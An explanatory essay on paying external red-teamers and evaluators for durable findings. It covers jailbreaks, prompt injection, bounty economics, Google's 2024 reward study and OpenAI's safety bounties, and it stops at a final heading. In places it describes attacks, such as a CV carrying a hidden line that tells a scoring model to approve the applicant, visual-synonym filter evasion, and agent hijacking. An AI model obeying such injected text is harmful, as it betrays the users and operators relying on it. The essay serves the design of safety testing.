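# Rewarding red-teamers and evaluators for durable rather than one-off findings

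## How outsiders are paid to test AI systems, and what makes a finding durable

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. Computer-security teams worked this way long before AI companies did. Developers of large AI models now red-team their products before and after release, and bring in outsiders for part of the work. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Outside testers may be individual specialists in a field such as medicine or law, academic groups, or firms that sell testing. They often know things that a developer's own staff do not, and they have less reason to go easy on the product.

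Much of this testing targets safeguards, the measures developers add to keep a model from producing harmful material or taking harmful actions. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they may add a classifier, a second program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak does this across a whole set of forbidden questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

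Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. A model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text, so an attacker can slip instructions into the material. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a company that asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later read. The danger grows when the model is an agent, which can act through tools such as a browser or an email account.

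An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's behaviour or abilities. It usually consists of a set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. When the prompts are attacks, the usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Red-teamers can find failures nobody has described yet, while an evaluation measures how common a known kind of failure is. Developers have made progress on both jailbreaks and injections, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records falling success rates for prompt injection. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, as UKTN reported in *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

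### Four ways of paying

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports that meet published rules. In *Announcing OpenAI's Bug Bounty Program* (2023), OpenAI offered $200 to $20,000 per report, depending on severity. A tester who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. A contest is a time-limited competition in which testers share a fixed prize pool, so each tester's earnings also depend on how well the others do.

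Contract work pays by the hour or by the project, regardless of what the tester finds. OpenAI paid invited experts to look for failures in GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and developers have also contracted specialist organisations to audit their models, as Patrick Levermore describes in *AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 study from the think tank Rethink Priorities. The fourth arrangement is a grant or fee for a larger piece of work, such as a complete evaluation, on terms agreed beforehand. OpenAI does something similar on a smaller scale by giving outside researchers credits to use its models for work on the risks of AI. Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, suggested to Levermore a hybrid of a bounty and a grant, in which the tester proposes a class of failure to demonstrate and the organiser sets a price before the work begins.

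A finding is whatever a tester submits for payment, from one prompt to a complete test. Someone has to sort and check findings before the tester is paid, which security teams call triage. None of the four arrangements determines whether the buyer gets a prompt or a test. A contractor can submit a list of screenshots, while a bounty program can require a working evaluation. Much depends on the format the buyer asks for. OpenAI usually gives its contracted red-teamers a format to follow, and Ahmad and colleagues list its common elements as prompts paired with the model's outputs, a category, a risk rating and notes on how the tester chose the rating. Such records are much easier to turn into an evaluation later.

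### Why a model failure differs from a software bug

Software bounties depend on a researcher demonstrating a flaw, the company reproducing it, and a programmer removing it by changing some code. Each of these steps is less certain with AI models.

The first difficulty is reproducing the failure. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that succeeds once may fail on the next try. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). Rarer failures still matter, because attackers can try again. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time (one minus the tenth root of one half), and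 a reviewer who tried such an attack three times would see it fail every time in roughly four cases out of five.

A developer can block a specific sentence, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on such filters because an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

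Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, trace AI vulnerabilities to the interaction between training data and training algorithm, so there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Removing a vulnerability may mean retraining the model, which is expensive and can make it worse at ordinary tasks, and sometimes removal is not feasible. They also note that people often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, which is a problem for anyone writing payment rules. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial-recognition camera may be attacking the system or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun.

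The contrast with software is a matter of degree. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors with no general fix. The industry patches the known ways of exploiting it and tries to make new ones difficult. The paper recommends treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, and each specific way of attacking it as a separate vulnerability. Security researchers already catalogue types of weakness (CWE) separately from individual cases (CVE).

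OpenAI's first bounty, opened in April 2023, instead excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of model answers unless they had a separate, verifiable effect on security. OpenAI's reason, given on the programme's page and quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, was that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report these issues through a separate form. General jailbreaks remain outside its public safety bounty in 2026.

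This is largely right about single prompts, but it is a weaker argument against paying. Three years earlier, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and colleagues had proposed bounties for bias and safety problems because outsiders had too little incentive to look for them and no formal process for reporting them. They acknowledged that the analogy with software was imperfect and warned that badly specified bounties could create perverse incentives. But they also argued that a developer might reasonably pay for a problem with no ready fix, because accurate documentation is valuable to the people who use the system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and dispute that repairs must be slow, since some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. On either view, it is useful to buy evidence about the class, and one prompt provides very little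 of it.

### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest

OpenAI had by then run a small experiment with open submissions. The official rules of its *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* let any eligible user report problematic outputs between 30 November and 31 December 2022, and offered up to twenty winners $500 each in credits for OpenAI's services. Three OpenAI employees judged the entries on three equally weighted criteria: whether an entry improved understanding of harms that could arise in ordinary use, whether it was novel or taught OpenAI something about the system, and whether it pointed to new ways of gathering feedback from more people.

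The contest drew about 1,500 entries, so the prize credit came to roughly $7 per entry. Rethink Priorities reports that one unnamed researcher felt the contest had revealed no new failure modes, although it did produce more examples of known ones. The researcher mainly blamed OpenAI's design of the contest, and in future would require each entrant to submit a set of examples pointing to one specific issue.

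This is one person's judgement, and outsiders could not check it because OpenAI had not published the entries by the time of Levermore's study. Staff spent about two days on the prize criteria and a few more on judging, and the whole contest took between a tenth and a hundredth of the time OpenAI gave to external red-teaming and auditing of GPT-4. Levermore sees some value even in repetitive entries, because a developer can learn from their frequency which kinds of failure are easiest to come across. Still, the complaint is consistent with the rules, which gave no credit for showing that a failure held up under rewording or recurred on related topics, and which limited each person to one prize. That prize was $500 whether the entrant had spent a week mapping a problem or had just pasted in a striking answer.

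### Four tests of durability

A finding is durable if it yields a test that can still detect failures in other settings, other models and later versions. A portfolio is a step towards such a finding. A finding can do well on one component of durability and badly on the rest.

One is breadth, meaning whether the finding works across different wordings and topics. A universal jailbreak works across topics by definition, but it may depend on one exact string and stop working when a single word changes, so a buyer has to check wordings and topics separately.

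Another is transfer, when an attack found on one model or task also works on another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave regard universal jailbreaks that work on different companies' models as the most potent kind. But Musser and colleagues note that attacks may not transfer even between versions of the same model, where a company keeps retraining it or customers adapt their own copies. When an attack does not transfer, the second model may lack the weakness, which is useful to know and not the tester's fault.

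A finding's durability also depends on whether a close variant of the attack still works after the developer has blocked the reported one. Testers of DALL-E 2 found they could get round its filters with visual synonyms, which are innocent descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones. Levermore gives the example of a horse asleep in a pool of red liquid, which evades a ban on violent images. A filter on that phrase would not block other descriptions of the same scene, so the durable part of the finding is the idea of the visual synonym.

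Finally, a finding's durability depends on whether other people can rerun it as a test. To do that, they need the prompts, the model settings, the number of repetitions and a scoring rule that does not depend on the discoverer's judgment. OpenAI has often turned findings into tests itself. Ahmad and colleagues write that, for DALL-E 3, staff used red-teamers' prompts as seeds and had GPT-4 generate many more. A classifier then checked whether the system had refused each request or rewritten it acceptably. Ahmad and colleagues present this as a way to get more from an expensive process, and they caution that results from a single round of testing may no longer hold once the model changes.

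How a tester writes up a finding matters a lot. Suppose a bookshop's assistant must never reveal how a novel ends, and a tester discovers that it reveals the ending when a customer asks for a pub quiz about the book. The tester could report this in three forms.

| | Single prompt | Family of prompts | Test generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop receives | One quiz request about one novel, with the reply | 60 requests covering 20 novels and three kinds of puzzle, with ten replies to each | A program that writes new requests for any novel in many puzzle formats, and a rule for recognising a revealed ending |
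| Wordings and topics | Unknown | Known for these novels and puzzles | Measured afresh on every run |
| Other models | One reply proves little either way | Comparable success rates | Comparable success rates, on requests the model has not seen |
| After a patch | Of no further use if the shop blocks that sentence | Useful until a developer trains on the 60 requests | Shows whether the repair extends to new novels and puzzles |
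| Rerun by others | By hand, with each person judging the reply | Yes, if a scoring rule comes with it | Yes, as long as someone maintains it |

The generator takes far more work. Whoever writes it has to compare the scoring rule with human judgement and include harmless questions, because an assistant that refused to discuss books at all would otherwise get a perfect score. The shop might also ask for a held-out set of novels that it keeps secret from contributors, so that nobody can tune results to them. A generator can also be shallow, producing thousands of near-copies of one prompt because it changes only the title.

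Now suppose the shop repairs its assistant and the generator finds no more revealed endings. The failure should disappear once the developer has fixed it, but the test should still be able to detect it. A score of zero could mean that the repair worked, that the developer trained the assistant on the test's own requests, or that the scoring rule misses endings phrased in a new way. The shop needs further checks to tell these apart. It can run the generator on the old version of the assistant, where a working test will still detect the failure. It can also try fresh novels and puzzles on the new version and have people read a sample of the replies.

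If the shop then reruns the generator on every new version, it has a regression test, which checks that an old failure has not returned. Years without a failure may be exactly what the shop wanted to buy. An evaluation that ranks models by ability, by contrast, stops being useful at saturation, when leading models do so well that it no longer tells them apart. If a buyer applied that standard to the bookshop's test and paid only while it kept catching failures, the buyer would penalise the tester whose report had led to a good repair.

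## Why a price per finding favours shallow ones, and what higher rewards change

The bookshop's tester could spend the same weeks writing the generator or submitting single prompts. If the shop pays the same amount for every accepted finding, the prompts will usually earn the tester more. This economic problem predates AI red-teaming, and the standard account of it starts with the examples of schoolteachers and factory workers.

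### Pay for what is counted draws effort from what is not

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when some are much easier to measure than others. In earlier models, which gave the worker a single task, stronger incentive pay makes people work harder, and its main drawback is that their pay depends more on luck. With several tasks, incentive pay also affects how workers divide their attention. The paper's leading example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may produce more items of lower quality or, where the factory can check quality, take poor care of shared machines.

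In the formal version the worker divides effort among tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer gains B(t) but may be unable to observe it. What the employer does observe is a set of signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the part that effort determines and ε is random noise. Suppose the wage is αᵀx + β, with a piece rate in α for each signal and a fixed salary β. Expressed as a certain sum of money, the job is then worth

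αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

to the worker. The first two terms are expected pay and the third is the cost of the effort. The last is a deduction for risk, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r), the noise in the signals (Σ) and the size of the piece rates.

Holmstrom and Milgrom then assume that the burden of work depends only on total effort, however it is divided among tasks. A higher piece rate for one task must therefore draw time away from the rest. They conclude that incentives for any one activity should be weaker the harder it is to measure the other activities competing for the same person's time. In some cases the best contract is a flat salary, even though the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

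Buyers of red-teaming can count accepted reports quickly, but checking whether a failure holds up under new wordings takes much longer. Nobody can know at submission whether it will survive the next patch. A bounty paid per accepted report therefore strongly rewards finding more failures, with no extra pay for durable ones. Testers who care about durability can still work on it, but they lose income by doing so.

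The model does not fit bounties exactly, because bounty hunters have no salary and can leave for another company's programme. A flat salary also works only if people have some other reason to do the job well, such as pride or the hope of being hired again. But the analysis suggests two remedies for a buyer who cannot measure everything. The buyer can pay less for the competing task, here the single prompts, or split the work, giving the easily measured part to one person on strong incentives and the rest to someone else on weaker ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a publication that pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. A developer could similarly buy single prompts through an open bounty and hire people on contract to build tests from them.

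### The hunter's comparison

Someone deciding what to work on can compare expected earnings per day, which are the chance of payment times the reward, divided by the days of work. The figures in this table are invented.

| | One-off prompt | General finding | General finding, with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of work | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that the work succeeds | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that someone else reports it first | ignored | ignored | 40% |
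| Chance of payment | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| Reward that yields $250 a day | $500 | about $16,700 | about $27,800 |

The one-off prompt pays $500 half the time for one day of work, or $250 a day on average. To match that rate, the general finding, which takes 20 days, must pay $5,000 on average. Since it succeeds only 30% of the time, its reward must be $5,000 divided by 0.3, or about $16,700. If there is also a 40% chance that somebody else finds it first, the chance of payment falls to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the reward must rise to about $27,800, which is about 56 times the one-off's reward for 20 times the work.

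The longer a project takes, the more likely a rival is to finish first. A 40% risk over 20 days corresponds to about 2.5% a day. If that daily risk stayed constant, a 40-day project would have a 64% chance of coming second. With the same 30% chance of success, it would need a reward of about $92,600, more than three times what the 20-day project needs.

A rival may also be an employee of the company. Google, for instance, closes a report if its own staff had already found the issue. It treats two bugs as duplicates if they stem from the same underlying problem, which makes sense for software because one repair usually fixes both. If the same rule applied to model failures, whoever submitted the first prompt could claim the reward for the whole class. A tester who spent 20 days mapping that class would lose the reward to someone who had already submitted a report after one day's work. If every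 prompt counted as a new finding instead, a tester with a general method would earn most by keeping the method secret and submitting the prompts it produces one at a time.

Even at the break-even reward of $27,800, many people would choose the one-offs. Twenty days of one-off work yield ten payments on average, with about a one-in-a-million chance of earning nothing, while someone seeking the general finding earns nothing 82% of the time. Anyone who depends on the income will want extra pay for that risk, which the last term in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula represents, so the break-even reward is a minimum.

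The value to the buyer may be well above that minimum. Suppose the bookshop reruns the generator on ten later versions of its assistant, and each run saves $3,000 of manual testing. The generator is then worth $30,000 to the shop, and more if other shops use it too. But a bounty that sets its reward by the seriousness of one revealed ending pays the tester only for the first report. The shop could pay some of the money later, as the generator proves useful, though the tester would have to wait for it.

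The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. A specialist who succeeds 60% of the time and has no rivals needs a reward of only about $8,300 to break even. One-off work may also run out, because a developer that blocks each reported prompt and rejects close copies will not pay the same person $250 a day for long. A buyer can lower the break-even reward without spending more on the prize by changing these conditions, for example by reserving a topic for one tester for a month.

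### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Economists would call hunters' response to price a supply elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. Measuring it requires a programme that changes its prices while little else changes. Earlier studies of hunters' productivity, such as Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner's 2013 study of vulnerability rewards programmes, used observational data. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) points out that such data gave little basis for saying what effect higher rewards have.

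Wang and colleagues at Google Research had a better opportunity to study the effect of higher rewards. In July 2024 Google raised its main bounty programme's rewards, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. This raised the reward for hard bugs relative to easy ones, which is what matters when hunters choose between them.

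The team counted distinct bugs that Google's reviewers classified as vulnerabilities between January 2023 and December 2024. The programme with higher rewards, together with a cloud programme that split off from it in October 2024, received 957 bugs from 487 people. The team compared these with 367 bugs from 199 people in Google's programmes for product abuse and open-source software, whose posted rewards did not change. It excluded bugs from special grants and live events. It ended the count at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools became popular with hunters.

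The study measures a bug's value by its tier, severity and merit. Tier depends on how sensitive the affected product is, and severity on how serious the attack is. A bug is high-merit if reviewers marked its report as exceptionally good.

The simplest test compares average monthly counts before and after July 2024, and it shows a rise of 12.94 bugs a month, or about 37%. A stricter test, the regression discontinuity design, fits a trend line on each side of the change and measures the jump between them in July, so that a steady increase that began earlier does not count as an effect. The estimated jump was 10.08 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8.01 to 28.16, which includes zero.

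The results for valuable bugs are stronger. High-merit bugs rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month, and top-tier bugs rose by 3.00 a month. In the stricter test, the estimated jumps were 2.34 a month for top-tier bugs (p = 0.028) and 3.95 for high-merit bugs (p = 0.067), so only the top-tier jump was significant at the usual 5% level. Bugs of high or critical severity rose from 9.88 to 15.33 a month, but their jump was not significant in the stricter test (p = 0.418). None of these types changed significantly in the comparison programmes.

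| | Bugs a month, before and after | Average reward paid, before and after | Supply elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.38 → 48.33 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For top-tier bugs, Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44.

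An elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the average reward brings in about a fifth more bugs, so raising rewards is an expensive way to get more of them. Multiplying the monthly bug counts by the average rewards gives a total of about $53,000 a month before the change and $202,000 after it, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Some of that money bought better bugs, but much of it went on higher payments for bugs Google would have received anyway.

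The large elasticities are less reliable than they look. The top tier's share of all bugs rose by 5.9 percentage points, or 628%, which implies that Google had previously received roughly one such bug every three months. A few extra reports produce a very large percentage increase from so low a base. Google also changed the categories in its reward table in July 2024. The old top column covered applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, while the new one covers a list of designated domains and anything with global impact. If reviewers labelled bugs differently after the change, that could account for part of the rise.

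The ratio's denominator is also a problem because Wang and colleagues use the average reward Google paid, which rises when posted rates rise but also when hunters submit better bugs. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though posted rates did not change. For high-merit bugs, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so the data do not show whether supply rose proportionally more or less than the reward.

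The team also repeated the analysis without anything related to Google's cloud products, in case publicity for the new cloud programme had attracted hunters. The rise in the total number of bugs disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. Both increases tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because hunters had by then found the more accessible of the difficult bugs. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that the higher rewards moved effort towards valuable bugs, but weak evidence about the exact size of the response.

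### Who found the additional bugs

Wang and colleagues split the hunters into veterans, who had submitted to the programme before, and newcomers. After the change, veterans contributed a larger share of the top-tier and high-merit bugs than before, but about the same share of all bugs. Over the same months, the share of bugs in the second-lowest tier fell by about half, while the share in the lowest tier did not fall. Experienced hunters seem to have stopped working on middling bugs and gone after the valuable ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of shift when an employer raises one piece rate and leaves another unchanged.

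Newcomers also contributed to the increase, though the number arriving each month hardly changed and most people who try the programme never find a valid bug. Their contribution came from a small group who were far more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers had been. Few of this group came from Google's other programmes. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher rewards may have attracted more skilled people or persuaded newcomers to work harder, and that some may have left other companies' bounties. If some did switch, other companies may have lost bug reports that Google gained, so the increase would overstate the benefit to software security as a whole. The team could not separate these explanations because they had no data on the newcomers' previous work.

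In the team's interpretation, bounties attract two groups. Incidental finders run into a bug while using a product and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. Professionals search for bugs as a main source of income and respond to the size of the reward. If so, raising all rewards mostly overpays the incidental finders, while raising only those for difficult work reaches the professionals. A buyer of durable AI tests would want the professionals and would have no reason to pay more for a single prompt.

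### High merit and durability

Better pay brought in three times as many high-merit reports. Wang and colleagues explain that this label often marks quality and novelty, and that engineers find it easier to turn such reports into changes to the product. Google's reviewers were not judging whether the findings were durable.

A report of that kind probably does well on one component of durability, since other people can follow its steps and reproduce the failure. The label does not show whether the same attack works on other products or whether a variant still works after the repair. It may favour narrow findings, because a bug with a single clear cause and repair is the easiest to act on. A bug can earn the label, disappear within a week and never matter again. For ordinary software that is a good outcome, and Google had no reason to record whether a report led to a lasting test.

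Tier and severity are even less useful to a buyer of tests, since they measure the damage an attack could do. An attack can be severe even if it depends on one exact string, and a test that detects a mild failure in every new model can be durable.

The study does support the more general point that a developer has to be able to identify a quality before it can pay more for it. Google could raise rewards for top-tier bugs because its reviewers already sorted bugs into tiers. A developer that wanted to pay more for breadth or for survival after a patch would first have to measure them, and well enough that hunters could not pass off superficial imitations. Until then, higher rewards will mainly bring in more of whatever the developer already counts.

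### From software to model failures

People who test models may respond differently for several reasons. One is that single prompts are probably easier to find than software bugs. Google's overall elasticity was low, and Wang and colleagues infer from this that hunters were already finding about as many simple bugs as they could. In a model that fails under many rewordings, hunters may be far from that limit. A higher price per prompt could then bring in many near-copies, and most of the extra work would fall to the people doing triage. AI-written reports have already added to that work in software.

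Model failures also make payment less predictable, because reviewers often cannot trace two reports to a single defect. A tester who cannot tell in advance whether a finding will count as new has to assume a lower chance of payment. A 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that bonuses improved online piecework when workers believed that more effort would lead to better results. A tester whose attack succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next has less reason to believe that more effort will help.

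Specialist labour may also be scarcer in AI safety testing. When OpenAI kept model-safety issues out of its first bounty in 2023, it argued that they needed a great deal of specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. If that is right, a hunter who wants to do more than submit a striking answer needs many days of work, and few people can do that work at any price. Google could attract veterans who already knew its software well. AI safety testing may have fewer such people to attract, and they may already work for developers or testing firms.

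The shift among veterans is the result most likely to carry over to AI red-teaming. It depends on people comparing two kinds of work and choosing the better-paid one, and a jailbreak specialist can do that as easily as someone looking for web vulnerabilities. Without data from an AI programme, any estimate of how far they would shift, or how many newcomers would join them, is a guess.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000, when it turned a bounty for one model into a continuing private programme. At the odds in the invented example with rivals, the old reward would have paid for 18 days of work and the new one would pay for 36. Comparing the number of valid entries before and after the increase would give a rough elasticity for model failures. The estimate would be harder to interpret than Google's because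 OpenAI added a new model, GPT-5.6, to the programme at the same time, and a rise in entries might only mean that the new model was easier to break.

### OpenAI's security bounty in November 2026

Bug hunters reported 14 flaws within a day of OpenAI opening its original bounty, which covers ordinary security flaws, in 2023 (Pringle, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, 2023). Most of the early payments were $200 to $300, and a few larger ones brought the average to $1,287.50. In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum payment from $20,000 to $100,000 (OpenAI, *Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025).

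The November 2026 changes mainly affect the levels below that maximum. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now pays, on average, over four times as much as before for flaws it rates medium or worse, measured at the middle of each price range. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000. Google, by contrast, had raised rewards most at the top and not at all at the bottom. If OpenAI's hunters respond to higher pay for severe bugs as Google's did, with an elasticity of about 0.24, the number of findings will rise by a much smaller percentage than the rewards.

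On top of the base reward, OpenAI now offers bonuses for good reports, loyalty and work on priority targets. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives an example that reaches the advertised maximum. An exceptional flaw earns $100,000, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.30 because the affected feature is recent and by 1.15 because the report is good. For a bug hunter at the highest loyalty level, the total is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15.

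The quality multiplier comes closest to rewarding depth. OpenAI wants a reliable demonstration that isolates the flaw, shows when an attacker could exploit it and proves the damage, because this helps engineers repair it. Such a demonstration might well become a regression test. But it concerns one flaw, and a hunter gets no more for showing that the same mistake occurs elsewhere. The bonus is also small compared with the extra work a general finding takes. On a base reward of $2,000, a 15% increase adds $300, which covers a little over one day at the rate in the invented example. That may persuade people to write up their existing findings more carefully, but it will not pay for another 19 days of research.

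Whether the loyalty levels reward depth depends on how hunters advance through them. According to Punto Informatico, the bonus goes to people who have taken part for longer. Keeping veterans makes sense because they supplied much of the increase in valuable bugs that Google saw, and someone who knows a product well should have better odds on a long project. But if hunters advance by accumulating accepted reports, the fastest way up is to submit many small ones, and the bonus would strengthen the bias toward shallow findings that it might otherwise correct.

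OpenAI's short campaigns, which have their own bonus pools for newly launched features, favour speed. Simple flaws are most likely to remain in new features, and a hunter who spends a month on one thorough investigation may miss the campaign. OpenAI has good reason to want early reports, because they let it repair a flaw before many people depend on the feature. Still, in the published example, the bonus for a recent feature is twice the bonus for a good report.

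OpenAI also applies the new rates to reports that were awaiting a decision, and it pays the difference on rewards granted in the 30 days before the announcement. This reassures hunters that they will not lose money by reporting promptly just before a rate increase, which matters to a company that has raised its rates twice in two years. The policy does not directly encourage deeper findings.

OpenAI's own security work is also changing the odds for outside hunters. Pogorelec reports that its engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, and OpenAI is bringing in researchers from the security firm Cathedral to test its defences with the same models. If the models mostly find simple flaws, outsiders will earn less per day from one-off work, which will make long investigations relatively more attractive. If the models also find difficult flaws, the chance of being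 beaten to a 20-day finding could rise from the example's 40% to, say, 70%, and the reward would have to double to about $55,600 to give anyone a financial reason to start.

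## What today's AI bounties pay for and what they exclude

OpenAI's security bounty now pays base rewards of up to $100,000 for flaws in ordinary software. In March 2026 the company opened a separate public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays up to $7,500 for reports of harmful behaviour by its AI products. Both this programme and Google's equivalent pay when an AI product leaks data or does damage through its actions, but exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI buy jailbreaks mainly through private programmes for vetted testers. Anthropic now offers up to $35,000 and OpenAI $50,000, but a tester earns the full amount only if the attack works on a whole list of forbidden questions.

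### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

Most of the programme concerns agents. OpenAI pays for text that reliably hijacks another user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak that user's data. It also accepts cases where one of its agents does something forbidden at scale on OpenAI's own website, and other harmful actions if the tester can show plausible and material harm. The remaining categories mostly protect OpenAI itself, covering leaks of its proprietary information and ways of evading account suspensions or controls on automated use.

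OpenAI's examples of jailbreaks it will not reward include getting a model to use rude language or to repeat what a search engine would easily find. The exclusion is much wider and also covers jailbreaks that expose dangerous information. OpenAI refers people who study those to its private campaigns.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward of $7,500 requires a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clear recommendations for dealing with it. OpenAI keeps discretion over every payment.

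*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI's programme as too narrow. It objects in particular to the 50% reproducibility rule, arguing that a serious vulnerability can do great damage even if it works in only one scenario. But the post applies the rule too broadly, since OpenAI's announcement limits it to prompt injection by third parties. The programme's general rules, which the post also quotes, allow "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

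The 50% threshold is strict even for prompt injection. An injection on a web page that works 30% of the time does not qualify, although about 300 of every 1,000 agents that read the page will obey it. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% can also fail to qualify by chance, because a reviewer who tries it ten times has a 38% chance of seeing fewer than five successes. However, the rule is easy to check and spares reviewers from rerunning a rare failure a hundred times. OpenAI could keep much of that benefit by fixing the number of attempts and paying less for lower success rates.

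The critic also reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six findings and that payments over the latest three months averaged $250, the programme's minimum. A few days after the launch, DIGIT had found two rewards averaging $500 on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the programme. Both reports can be right only if the critic looked at least three months after those two payments, because including them would raise the average above $250. In that case, OpenAI would have paid about $2,000 in all for the six findings. When the critic looked, the older security bounty had rewarded 417 findings, with a recent average of $590.95.

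The critic dates the programme from July 2025, but that is when OpenAI opened its first biology bounty. It announced the public safety programme on 25 March 2026. Six rewards in three or four months is still few, but less striking than six in a year. The critic thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. There is no public record of accepted and rejected reports, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. The low payment may be enough to explain the small number of rewards. At $250 a report, even a tester who was certain of payment could afford only one day's work on each, at the rate in the earlier invented example.

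### The demand for a discrete fix

OpenAI will also consider problems outside its listed categories, case by case, if they show a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The remediation requirement favours findings that are easy to patch. Suppose one tester discovers that the bookshop's assistant issues refunds without checking who placed the order. The shop can apply the obvious fix in an afternoon. Another tester shows that the assistant reveals endings in a dozen kinds of puzzle. She can suggest more training or a classifier, without knowing whether either would work. Her report could become the test generator the shop needs, but the refund report fits the rule much better.

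Outsiders have difficulty proposing repairs to a model because they can see what it does but have no access to its training data or the classifiers around it. They can more easily suggest adding a missing permission check or a confirmation screen. A rule that asks them for a remedy will therefore shift their attention from the model to the product around it.

The bias has limits, since OpenAI pays for prompt injection findings without requiring a discrete fix, even though David C doubts that a complete fix will ever exist. The requirement for a discrete fix matters most for problems outside the listed categories, including any new kind of failure that OpenAI did not anticipate.

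There is still a good practical case for the rule. If a report comes with a remedy, an engineer can act on it that week, and both sides can tell when the matter is closed. Duplicates are also easier to recognise, as in ordinary software. Without some such condition, anyone could ask for money for a screenshot of a strange answer, and the response to the ChatGPT Feedback Contest suggests that many people would.

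Google's bounties do not always require a defect that can be removed. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature. Google rewarded people who pointed out these risks, even though it expected only to protect the features from large-scale misuse, not to disable them. OpenAI could similarly accept a test that shows whether an attempted repair has worked, instead of requiring a remedy. Its engineers would still have something to act on, and the tester would not need inside knowledge.

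### Google and other developers

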